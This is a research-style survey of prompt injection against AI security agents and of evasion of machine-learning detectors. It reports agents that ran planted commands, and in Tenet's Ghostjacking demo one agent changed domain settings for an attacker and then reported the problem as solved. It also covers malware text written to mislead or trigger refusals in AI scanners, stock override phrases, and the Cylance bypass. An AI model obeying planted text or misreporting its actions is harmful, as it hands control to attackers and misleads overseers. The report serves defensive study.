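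In these trials, the attacker caused a burst of errors that set off an alert, and the alert started the agent. Another test used agents that inspected the system on a schedule. It used the combination that had been hardest to fool, Flash on GPT-4.1, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

The applications had no real fault during the attacks, so the agent had no true diagnosis to find instead of the planted one. An attacker could reproduce this by attacking when the applications are working normally, but the success rate might be lower during a real fault.

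### Poor judgement rather than obedience

Pasquini and colleagues also replaced their false diagnoses with ten stock phrases of the kind people use to make a chatbot abandon its instructions. They tested the phrases on the easiest target, a ReAct agent on GPT-4o running the social network, and switched off the model's external safeguards. None of the phrases worked. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. In 42.9% it ignored the text, and in 3.6% it ran out of steps.

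Developers have trained models to refuse stock phrases telling them to drop their task. A false diagnosis supplies the cause and repair that the operator asked for, so the agent reaches a harmful answer while still working on its assigned task. Pasquini and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what its designers wanted, though here the attacker provides the shortcut.

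The agents may have been easy to persuade because they were poor at diagnosis and had no good explanation of their own to weigh against a planted one. In a separate test with no attacker, Flash on GPT-4.1 completed about half of its attempts at 12 benchmark tasks involving real faults, but it failed all nine attempts at the three tasks that asked it to analyse a fault.

The comparison does not fully separate the agent's judgement from its obedience to instructions, because the planted diagnosis also recommended a specific repair. A cleaner test would plant only the false cause and check whether the agent arrived at the harmful repair on its own. The ten phrases were also generic, and the researchers tried them on only one combination, so a better-disguised order might still work.

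Commercial filters also missed plausible planted text. Pasquini and colleagues tested three prompt-injection detectors on their false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%. Shah found similar results in April 2026 with 32 texts planted in cloud logs. Microsoft's filter flagged one and Google's none, though both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format.

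### Why the application mattered

The application affected the success rate more than any other factor in the study, slightly more than the model did. In 9 of the 20 failed runs, the planted text never reached the agent. In 7, the agent ignored the text or followed only part of it, and in 4 it recognised an attack. The text therefore reached the agent in 171 of the 180 runs and misled it in 160 of those, or 94%.

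Most of the failed attacks on the shop failed because the planted text did not reach the agent. Only 5.5% of the attacker's requests there left any text in the telemetry, compared with 22% on the hotel site and 75% on the social network. The attack on the shop still succeeded 92% of the time, since the agent has to read only one suitable record. The hotel site recorded the text more often than the shop but in a distorted form, and was harder to attack. Reducing the number of records that contain outsiders' text may therefore achieve little unless the number falls almost to zero.

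### Eight models and the same planted commands

Shah's benchmark, *LogJack*, compares models more systematically. It has 32 attack texts and, for comparison, ten harmless records. Six of the attack texts try to make the agent run the attacker's code. Shah placed all the texts and records in real Amazon cloud services. The agents could read them and attempt any command, but the test software intercepted every command before it ran.

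Each model received each attack text five times under each set of instructions, giving 160 trials. In the "active" condition, the agent was told it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. In the "passive" condition, it was also told to report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The table shows the results from 9 and 10 April 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly, active | Same, passive | Attempted any dangerous command, active | Same, on harmless records |
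|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
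| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0–2.3) | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o have almost the same interval, so the test does not show which has the higher true rate. The upper limit of 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumes 160 independent trials, but each text appeared five times. If a model always reacted to a given text in the same way, Shah would have had only 32 independent observations per model. The upper limit for Sonnet would be about 11%, and its interval would overlap with the one for Opus. The intervals also do not apply to texts that Shah did not write.

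The two sentences that Shah added for the passive condition cut GPT-4o's rate from 52.5% to zero. In a third condition, Shah told the agents to carry out any fix directly. For the six texts meant to run code, GPT-4o complied in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 in the active condition. Llama 3.3 70B's count fell from 29 to 19, for no obvious reason. Neither Claude model ran any of that code under any instructions.

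So the company that writes an agent's instructions can affect the result as much as the attacker can. But an instruction does not remove the agent's ability to act. Llama still had its tools in the passive condition and kept using them.

Counting only exact copies of the planted command misses some failures. Devstral 2 copied the command exactly in 15.6% of trials but attempted some dangerous command in 57.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted text as suspicious, removed the most obviously malicious part, and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

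Sonnet never copied a planted command, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it, even though it detected that text in 71.9% of trials. Opus attempted dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on attack texts, so its attempts look more like a general tendency to intervene than an effect of the planted text. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and had not validated the method, so these rates are rougher than those based on exact matches.

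Shah's results match those of Pasquini and colleagues on which texts work. GPT-4o resisted a blunt override in all five trials but followed a text that looked like routine company procedure in all five. Devstral 2 justified one planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution. Llama's 44% on harmless records may have a similar cause, because some of those records described repairs that staff had already completed, and an agent that repeats any repair it reads about is dangerous even without an attack.

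### Blocked requests that misled agents later

On 9 August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated attacks called "Ghostjacking" at DEF CON. In the best-known one, Cloudflare's web firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded its text. When somebody later asked an agent to review the blocked events, the agent changed the protected company's domain settings so that an attacker could receive its web traffic and email. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reported the problem as solved.

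The attack worked in nine of ten tries against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. With only ten tries, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog, a monitoring service, and Sentry, which tracks software errors. A false alert in Datadog led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and reveal cloud credentials. Sentry's agent, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A separate coding agent acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code.

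These were laboratory tests by a company that sells protection against rogue agents. PointGuard AI, which also sells such protection, says in *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* that nobody had confirmed an attack of this kind on a working system. Tenet's related work in June did reach outside the laboratory. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

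Estimates of how many organisations are exposed need more care. SC Media reports that Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up. *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026) explains that Tenet's larger figure of 15,000 organisations is an extrapolation from 73 public documents connected with 48 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, but its figures cover companies that use Cloudflare or Datadog, many of which may never have connected an agent that can make changes.

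Tenet told all three platforms about the attacks in June. Tenet says they fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledged that they could not fix the underlying weakness on their side. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quote no statement from the platforms. According to Tenet, Sentry added a content filter after the June work, but Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw Tenet had found in its desktop application.

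The platforms reasonably argue that a firewall log should record what the attacker sent, and that the customer decides which agent reads the log and what else that agent may do. However, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report that the test used Cloudflare's own recommended set-up, so the customer had not done anything unusual.

### Permissions, approval and models

| Test | What the agent could do | Human approval | Model | Result |
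|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Read telemetry, issue commands, submit a fix | Not tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Proposed the harmful fix in 96% and 84% of trials |
| Shah, active | Read records, attempt any command | None | Eight models | Ran the exact command in 0% to 86.2% of trials |
| Shah, passive | The same, with an instruction not to fix anything | None | Eight models | 0% to 30.0% |
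| Tenet, Cloudflare | Read firewall events, change domain settings | Someone requested the review, with no later approval reported | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changed the settings in 9 of 10 tries |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in Shah's test (0 of 160) but one of the highest in the table in Tenet's (9 of 10), a gap too large to be chance. The results may differ partly because Shah looked for an exact command and Tenet looked for a result. The model also ran in different software and had a different task in each test.

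Tenet may also have adapted its text to the model, while Shah used fixed texts. In another laboratory test, Tenet used one AI session to attack a second, using each refusal to work out what wording the target would accept. It is unclear whether the Cloudflare text came from this process. Either way, a low attack success rate on a fixed set of texts is weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker.

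When an agent can act, the earlier formula for misleading a model, s × r × m, needs two more factors:

P(harm) = d × j × a × h

Here d replaces s × r as the chance that the text reaches the agent, and j replaces m as the chance that the agent then adopts the attacker's plan. The new factors are a, the chance that the agent's permissions allow the action, and h, the chance that no person stops it. In the trials by Pasquini and colleagues, d was about 95% and j about 94%. They did not measure a or h. If a reviewer had rejected half of the harmful fixes, the overall rate would have fallen from 89% to about 44%, but nobody knows whether reviewers would catch that many.

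None of these studies changed an agent's permissions while keeping everything else the same, so the case for narrow permissions rests mainly on logic. An agent with no means of changing domain settings cannot change them, whatever it reads. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends read-only access for agents that read logs. Cloudflare (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement in its own managed security service, where agents give recommendations to human analysts.

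*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) gives a small practical example. A customer's note appeared in an error message from Cypress, a tool for testing websites, and reached an agent that triages such errors. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs in November 2026, but the limits on the agent contained the failure.

The Sentry demonstration complicates this defence because Seer did not have to run anything itself. It only had to pass its conclusion to an agent that could. A team that wants to limit the damage has to consider what every agent later in the chain may do with a read-only agent's report.

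### Newer models or narrower permissions?

The three models with the highest rates in Shah's test are also the oldest of the eight, and GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models resist planted text better. But the models also come from different companies and were trained differently, and the passive condition produced low rates even on old models. A newer model also isn't guaranteed to resist, since Claude Opus 5 always followed text that imitated a trusted source in the role-spoofing tests of October 2026.

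To separate the two explanations, researchers could run an older and a newer model from the same company in the same agent software. They would test each model with read-only access, then with a short list of approved actions, then with freedom to run any command. The attackers would spend equal effort adapting their text to each model. For every trial, the researchers would record whether the agent accepted the false diagnosis, whether it attempted a harmful change, and whether the attempt succeeded.

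If the rates are low because the models are newer, newer models should adopt fewer false diagnoses than older ones even when they can run any command. If the rates are low because of permissions, older and newer models should adopt false diagnoses about equally often, and tighter permissions should reduce only the number of completed changes. The trials should also include real faults, because a model could score perfectly against attackers by refusing to repair anything.

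An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 2% would require roughly 135 different texts in each group. *LogJack* has 32, and repeating each one more often would not make up for the missing texts.

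## What have real attackers done?

In all of these tests, researchers played the attacker. To decide what to defend against first, a security team also needs to know what criminals and spies do. Real attacks are the most direct evidence, though finding one does not show that it worked. When researchers defeat a commercial product, they show that a weakness exists outside the laboratory, but not that anyone exploits it. Surveys of practitioners cover many organisations, but respondents can only report attacks they noticed.

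Attackers have written text aimed at the language models that scan files, software packages and email. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of an attacker misleading a SOC agent with text planted in logs. There also seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker using adversarial machine learning against a network intrusion detector, though such a case would be hard to recognise.

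### "Real attackers guess"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that researchers worry about the wrong attacks. The idea grew out of a July 2022 seminar, which opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning. Most respondents apparently did not see the attacks in the research literature as a problem. Several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess".

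Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. This is weak evidence on its own, because the database includes an incident only if somebody recognises it.

The researchers also got data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old tricks that still caused trouble for a modern detector.

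This sample probably left out the most successful attacks. It contained pages close to the detector's decision boundary, whereas a more successful attack would have produced a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. Researchers also can't tell from a finished page whether the attacker calculated a gradient or used trial and error.

Another case was Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker who fails cannot easily tell which part to work on. An attack that fools one neural network in a laboratory may therefore achieve little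 against the whole system.

The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The winners needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers in this field usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which would make the winners' attack look like little more than half the work even though it may have taken them longer.

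Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of the 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether an attacker would choose such an attack over a method that takes less money or effort.

Despite its title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* answers the question of whether they do with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Later papers often repeat the title's claim without adding evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) cites the paper for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but does not report a new search for such evidence.

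Learned detectors may still face evasion even if no criminal ever computes a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not use gradients, but points out that they could make random changes and keep those that work best. Verkerken and colleagues' password-guessing attack evaded detectors without any calculation.

### The Cylance bypass

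In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether programs were malicious. They had noticed that the product was strongly biased in favour of one harmless program. Adding text from that program to the end of malicious files left the malware itself unchanged and working, but the product usually classified the files as benign.

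The method succeeded with all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019. On a larger set of 384 samples, PostQuantum's *Adaptive Attacks Against ML Detection* (2026) gives success rates of 83.59% for the basic version and 88.54% for a stronger one. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of security flaws. Nobody seems to have explained the difference between these rates.

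The researchers had decrypted the model file and could run the product's own scoring code on their files, so they did not have to guess, though they computed no gradients. One of them told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about one week in total. Once the method was public, CERT/CC judged that even unsophisticated attackers could use it.

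This is fairly good evidence for Wagner and Soto's argument that somebody will obtain the code of a widely used detector. It applies less well to network detectors, which usually stay on equipment the defender controls. Antivirus software, by contrast, runs on the customer's computer, so an attacker can buy a copy and test files on it in private.

Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the researchers published their method. The patch added checks for tampering, adjusted the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected it to stop the published method, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed others.

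The AI Incident Database lists the bypass only as a demonstration by researchers. It is unknown whether criminals used the method in the three days before the patch.

### Malware that addresses the analyst

Security teams now use language models to examine suspicious programs, and malware authors have started putting instructions to those models in their code. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) found that the program contained an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. When the researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis.

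Skynet looked more like a prototype than finished malware. It set up resources that it never used, and displayed the data it had collected instead of sending it to the attacker. Check Point Research could only speculate about why the author had included the text, and mentioned curiosity as one possibility.

The security company Koi found a malicious package on npm, a public registry of reusable JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code and stole passwords and other secrets from the computers that installed it. It also contained a sentence that described the code as legitimate. No part of the program used that sentence, so the attacker presumably meant it for an AI scanner. Koi does not know whether it fooled any.

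The npm package's history suggests that the attacker did not need to manipulate AI detection. Another organisation had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm did not remove the package, and the attacker kept publishing updates. Vulnerability databases listed only that earlier version, so changing the version number was enough to get past them. Nearly two years later, the newest version carried no warning, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reported almost 17,000 installs.

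### Asking for a refusal

In June 2026, attackers tried to stop AI scanners from giving any verdict. They used Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages and whose source code is public. According to Zscaler, a wave on 8 June added text to Python packages to mislead AI scanners. SC Media reported that the whole campaign had affected 473 package files since 1 June, but that figure measures the worm's spread, not how often the text worked.

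In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) analysed one malware sample for the software company JFrog. The file opened with text that resembled a request for classified information about weapons, rather than a claim that the file was safe. The attacker wanted to set off the guardrail, a separate safety layer that screens a model's input and output and replaces the answer with a refusal when it finds something forbidden.

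JFrog gave the same file to several models in June 2026, using chatbots, programming interfaces (APIs), a coding agent and a local computer.

| Model | How JFrog used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every set-up tested, including the chatbot and Claude Code | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | API | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT | Every set-up tested | Identified the planted text and the malicious code |
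| DeepSeek | Every set-up tested | Identified the planted text and the malicious code |
| Qwen | Local computer | Identified the planted text and the malicious code |

The results for Gemini show that the model's name alone does not predict the outcome. In the blocked cases, the models had often begun to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail deleted the response. A more capable model behind the same guardrail would not have helped. Claude did badly here even though Claude models had some of the lowest rates in Shah's test of planted commands. The test covered only one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

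A refusal does no harm if the scanner treats it as an unfinished check. But suppose the scanner blocks a package only when the model calls it malicious. A refusal then has the same effect as a clean verdict, and the package goes through. If the guardrail stops the analysis of a share b of malicious files, and the model misses a share m of the rest, the scanner's overall miss rate is

b + (1 − b) · m

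If the scanner refuses to give a verdict on 60% of malicious files (b) and misses 5% of the rest (m), it misses 62% overall. The team might not notice, because the miss rate among files that received a verdict is still 5%. A refused file has not passed the scan, so it should get another check.

Conventional tools could still catch the sample because it ran code during installation, which a package containing only type definitions, as this one claimed to be, has no need to do. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes a technical analysis of spyware that used text about nuclear and biological weapons in the same way. That analysis found that the trick worked only against weak systems that rely on a language model first, and did not affect fixed rules or monitoring of the program's behaviour.

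### Fake failures and inflated reports

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt, in Mac malware that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, before the June wave of Shai-Hulud. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or a lack of memory. They imitate the format of a triage agent's own prompt, apparently to make the agent believe its session is failing and give up. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea, so interest in the technique is not limited to amateurs.

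SentinelLABS explained what the messages were designed to do, but did not report that they had worked on any agent. However, a summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) states that the malware causes triage agents to misinterpret or abort their analysis, and that this makes data theft possible. The page labels the summary as AI-generated and notes that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counted incidents from such summaries would record this attack as successful without evidence.

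### Phishing emails with a second reader

Email security is closer to the work of a SOC agent because some products use an agent to investigate messages and give a verdict. In August 2025, Cyber Security News described a phishing campaign with hidden text aimed at AI tools in SOCs. Apostol (2025) more cautiously called it "possible" prompt injection in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*.

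The clearest case is a phishing email that Scholten and Filar described in June 2026 in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. It contained a hidden block of text that imitated browser data and an AI assistant's own reasoning. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime, an email security company whose agent flagged it as malicious. They acknowledge that some of the fake data may have had another purpose, such as helping the attackers track their campaign.

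Such emails are rare. Their colleagues Bertiger and Wescott wrote in a May 2026 post that the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines is less than 1% of what they see. Attackers more often hide a lot of harmless text in the email, such as a real shoe company's newsletter or part of a romance novel, so that the message as a whole resembles legitimate mail. Fogla and colleagues used a similar method against PAYL in 2006, when they gave an attack the byte frequencies of normal traffic. The hidden newsletter is therefore evidence that real attackers try to evade learned detectors, although they do it with copied text and no apparent calculation. Sublime caught both examples in the post.

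Steve Wilson, who leads a project on AI security at OWASP, told ReversingLabs that he sees signs of attackers experimenting with indirect prompt injection and selling tools for it, but no evidence that it has become a routine, large-scale technique in email. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing such tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

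None of these cases involved a log-reading agent or a network detector. This matters because the author of a file or email, or the owner of a web page, controls far more of what the model reads than an outsider whose text ends up in a log. Tenet's Ghostjacking reached agents through logs, but only in a laboratory demonstration.

### How much does the silence mean?

A lack of confirmed attacks is only reassuring if somebody would have noticed and reported them. If there had been n attacks, and each had an independent chance r of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

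(1 − r)ⁿ

If there had been 50 attacks and each independently had a 10% chance of being published, the chance that none would be published is about 0.5%, so a lack of published reports would be strong evidence against that many attacks. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of no reports would be about 61%, and their absence would be very weak evidence.

Probably only a small share of successful evasions of network detectors are ever identified. A successful evasion produces no alert, and an investigator who later finds the intrusion may see only that the detector missed it. Email is easier to study because a person receives the message and can report it, while a network flow has no such recipient. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues examined phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, which was possible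 only because the recipients had reported them.

Text planted in logs, by contrast, is stored in the SIEM, where an investigator can search for it later. But the security team has to think of searching, and it has no reason to if a triage agent closed the alert. There may also have been few attacks to find. SOC agents are new, and attackers have little reason to study a defence before many sites use it, as Wagner and Soto argued about detectors.

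Most of the companies that reported these cases sell protection, so they gain from making attacks sound alarming. They would also gain from publishing a confirmed attack that succeeded against another company's product, so the absence of such a report is slightly more informative. A company whose own product failed has less reason to report it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid a researcher who had found prompt-injection flaws in their coding agents, one of them a tool for security reviews, without publishing advisories. A company might be just as quiet about a real attack.

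Vendors' statistics also leave out attacks that their products failed to detect. In August 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published an analysis of 405 samples of malware that used AI in some way. PostQuantum reports that only 12 had appeared on real customers' computers, and that the company's products had blocked all of them. However, the data from those computers ended in June 2025, and a sample that no product recognised could not have been counted as blocked. The study also examined attackers' use of AI rather than their attempts to deceive it.

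The remaining explanation is that attackers have easier methods that still work. Old tricks caused trouble for the phishing detector, and a new version number was enough for the npm package. This explains the lack of gradient attacks on network detectors quite well, because such attacks take expertise and may gain the attacker nothing. The explanation is less convincing for planted text. Adding a paragraph to a malicious file takes almost no effort, and attackers have already tried it several times, though nobody has confirmed that it worked. They will probably try it on SOC agents too if those agents become common.

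### What incident reports would need to include

Most reports of planted text describe the text but don't show whether it worked. To show that, an investigator would need to record which model read the text, what verdict the model gave, and whether another control stopped the attack. The investigator could then rerun the case several times without the text to rule out an ordinary mistake by the model. JFrog's test partly does this for a file scanner, but no comparable report exists for a SOC agent that faced a real attacker.

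SIEM providers could also search the logs they already store for text addressed to a language model, and publish how many attempts they found per million records. They would need to separate security tests from attacks, since researchers and hired testers plant such text too. Even a count of failed attempts would show whether attackers have started to try.

For learned detectors, the best source of evidence would be intrusions that a team discovered without the detector, such as through a stolen file or a tip from the police. Investigators could run the recorded traffic through the detector and compare it with traffic from ordinary versions of the same attack. A difference that serves no purpose except to lower the detector's score would suggest deliberate evasion. Investigators should publish how many intrusions they examined and how many appeared to involve deliberate evasion.

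## Can protection be added after the system is built?

Putting off protection against adversarial attacks makes sense only if a team can add it later with the resources it will have. Designers who wait usually cite convention or a lack of test data, and the shortage of confirmed attacks gives them another reason.

Google added protection to one model in Gmail after it was already in use. Gmail checks attachments for known signatures, and then a neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. Google had released Magika as open source, so attackers could practise on an exact copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reported in October 2025 that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time. The researchers then developed a defence with Google's engineers, who put it into Gmail.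 Against the new version, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time.

The two figures describe different attackers, because the researchers designed the defence assuming that Google could keep a few parts of the system secret. Google also owned the model and the whole pipeline around it, whereas a company that buys its detector may have to wait for the supplier to add a defence.

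### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers create attack examples, give them their correct labels and train the detector on them. In the notation used earlier, the detector they want is

f* = argmin over f of Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(φ(x) + δ))

For each training example, the inner step searches for the change δ that most worsens the detector's performance. The outer step then adjusts the detector to perform well despite that change. Δ is the set of changes the engineers have decided to prepare for, and the method has no guarantee against changes outside it.

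A team can do this to a detector already in use if it has kept its labelled data. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, tested it on the UNSW-NB15 dataset against two feature-space attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 19.79% to 0.81% for ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model, and from 59.70% to 3.89% for Carlini-Wagner, which uses the model's internals to find very small changes. Creating 12,666 training examples took 40 minutes for ZOO and 44 for Carlini-Wagner, or about five examples a second. At that speed, a million examples would take more than two days, which is a problem for a team that retrains daily.

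The choice of Δ, the set of changes allowed in the training attacks, matters more than the computing time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested further training of a finished Windows malware detector on examples from two attacks. PGD edits the feature vector, while MalGuise alters the program itself and keeps it working. Without a defence, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time. Training against PGD cut its success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training against MalGuise cut its rate to 5.1%, but neither defence helped against the other attack. An outsider can normally carry out only attacks like MalGuise, so training on the more convenient feature-space examples would not have protected the detector against them.

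A more thorough version of the MalGuise defence lowered the attack's success rate a little further, to 3.2%. It also reduced malware detection by 32% to 44% and had 76.8 times the training overhead.

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples sometimes protects a detector against realistic attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that it gave a botnet detector 99.70% accuracy against realistic attacks but did not help a malware detector. In the botnet case, the realistic and unrealistic attacks mostly changed the same features. A team can check for this overlap before starting the training.

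The loss of ordinary accuracy may also shrink with time. In *REPLICANT* (2026), adversarial training lowered malware detectors' first-month F1 scores by an average of 5.6 or 3.1 points, depending on the method. But most of the detectors held up slightly better than without the training as malware changed over the following months.

### Combining several detectors

An attack that fools one model may not fool the others, so a team could have several models vote. Alatawi's *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* tested this in September 2026 with eight attacks and fifteen models. Voting alone hardly helped, since attacks succeeded 52% to 60% of the time against three kinds of ensemble, compared with an average of 56% against single undefended models. The abstract gives that average as 41% and does not explain the difference. An ensemble of adversarially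 trained models cut the success rate to 3%.

| Attack | Ensemble alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| FGSM | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| One version of Carlini-Wagner | 9% | 39% | 0% |

ZOO still succeeded 27% of the time against the combination.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works. Alatawi used the same eight attack methods for training and testing, and aimed every attack at one undefended neural network, never directly at the finished ensemble. The defended models had a separate category for altered traffic, and another model could identify the attack method with 97% accuracy. The methods evidently leave recognisable traces in the data, which the defence may have learned.

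*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes another adversarially trained ensemble. After a generative model had disguised the attacks, the ensemble detected 87.55% of them in one dataset and 91.24% in another. However, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier had a higher F1 score in every condition.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, did test attackers who knew the defence. Their system runs six models on each flow and calculates a suspicion score:

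S = αH + βD + γA

H measures how uncertain the combined prediction is, D measures how much the models disagree, and A measures how far the flow lies from normal traffic. The system learns the weights α, β and γ from examples of attacks. In March 2026, Olukola and Rahimi reported that informed attackers succeeded only 4.2% of the time.

In the same test, the defended system did slightly worse under that attack than an ordinary ensemble of the six models, with 94.4% accuracy compared with 95.8%. The 4.2% therefore matches the ordinary ensemble's error rate, not the defended system's, which was 5.6%. The attackers also never managed to lower the suspicion score, so they were probably too weak to test the defence.

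The defence also reduced accuracy on unaltered traffic from 98.3% to 96.3%. If all the extra errors were false alarms, the example network with a million events a day would get about 20,000 more false alarms daily. Speed is much less of a problem, since the system could process a million flows in under four minutes. On a second dataset, the defence did not improve accuracy (52.7%, against 52.9% without it).

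### Features that outsiders can hardly change

Instead of training a detector to withstand altered features, a team can stop using the features that are easy to alter. elShehaby and Matrawy's Perturb-ability Score estimates how easily an attacker could change each feature by altering real traffic. It combines five numbers:

- 0 for an address, port or protocol code that the attack depends on, otherwise 1
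- 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature, rising to 1 for a feature with more than 255 possible values
- 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ, where c is the number of closely correlated features
- 0 if an outsider cannot influence the feature, 0.5 if it is hard to do so indirectly, otherwise 1
- 0.5 if changing the feature means changing the whole flow, otherwise 1

The score is the fifth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. Take the average size of the packets a client sends, and suppose two other features correlate closely with it. The third number is then 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the fifth is 0.5 because an average depends on every packet:

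(1 × 1 × 0.625 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.79

elShehaby and Matrawy treat 0.87 and above as easy to change, so this feature falls in the middle group. In UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 features scored zero and 18 were easy to change.

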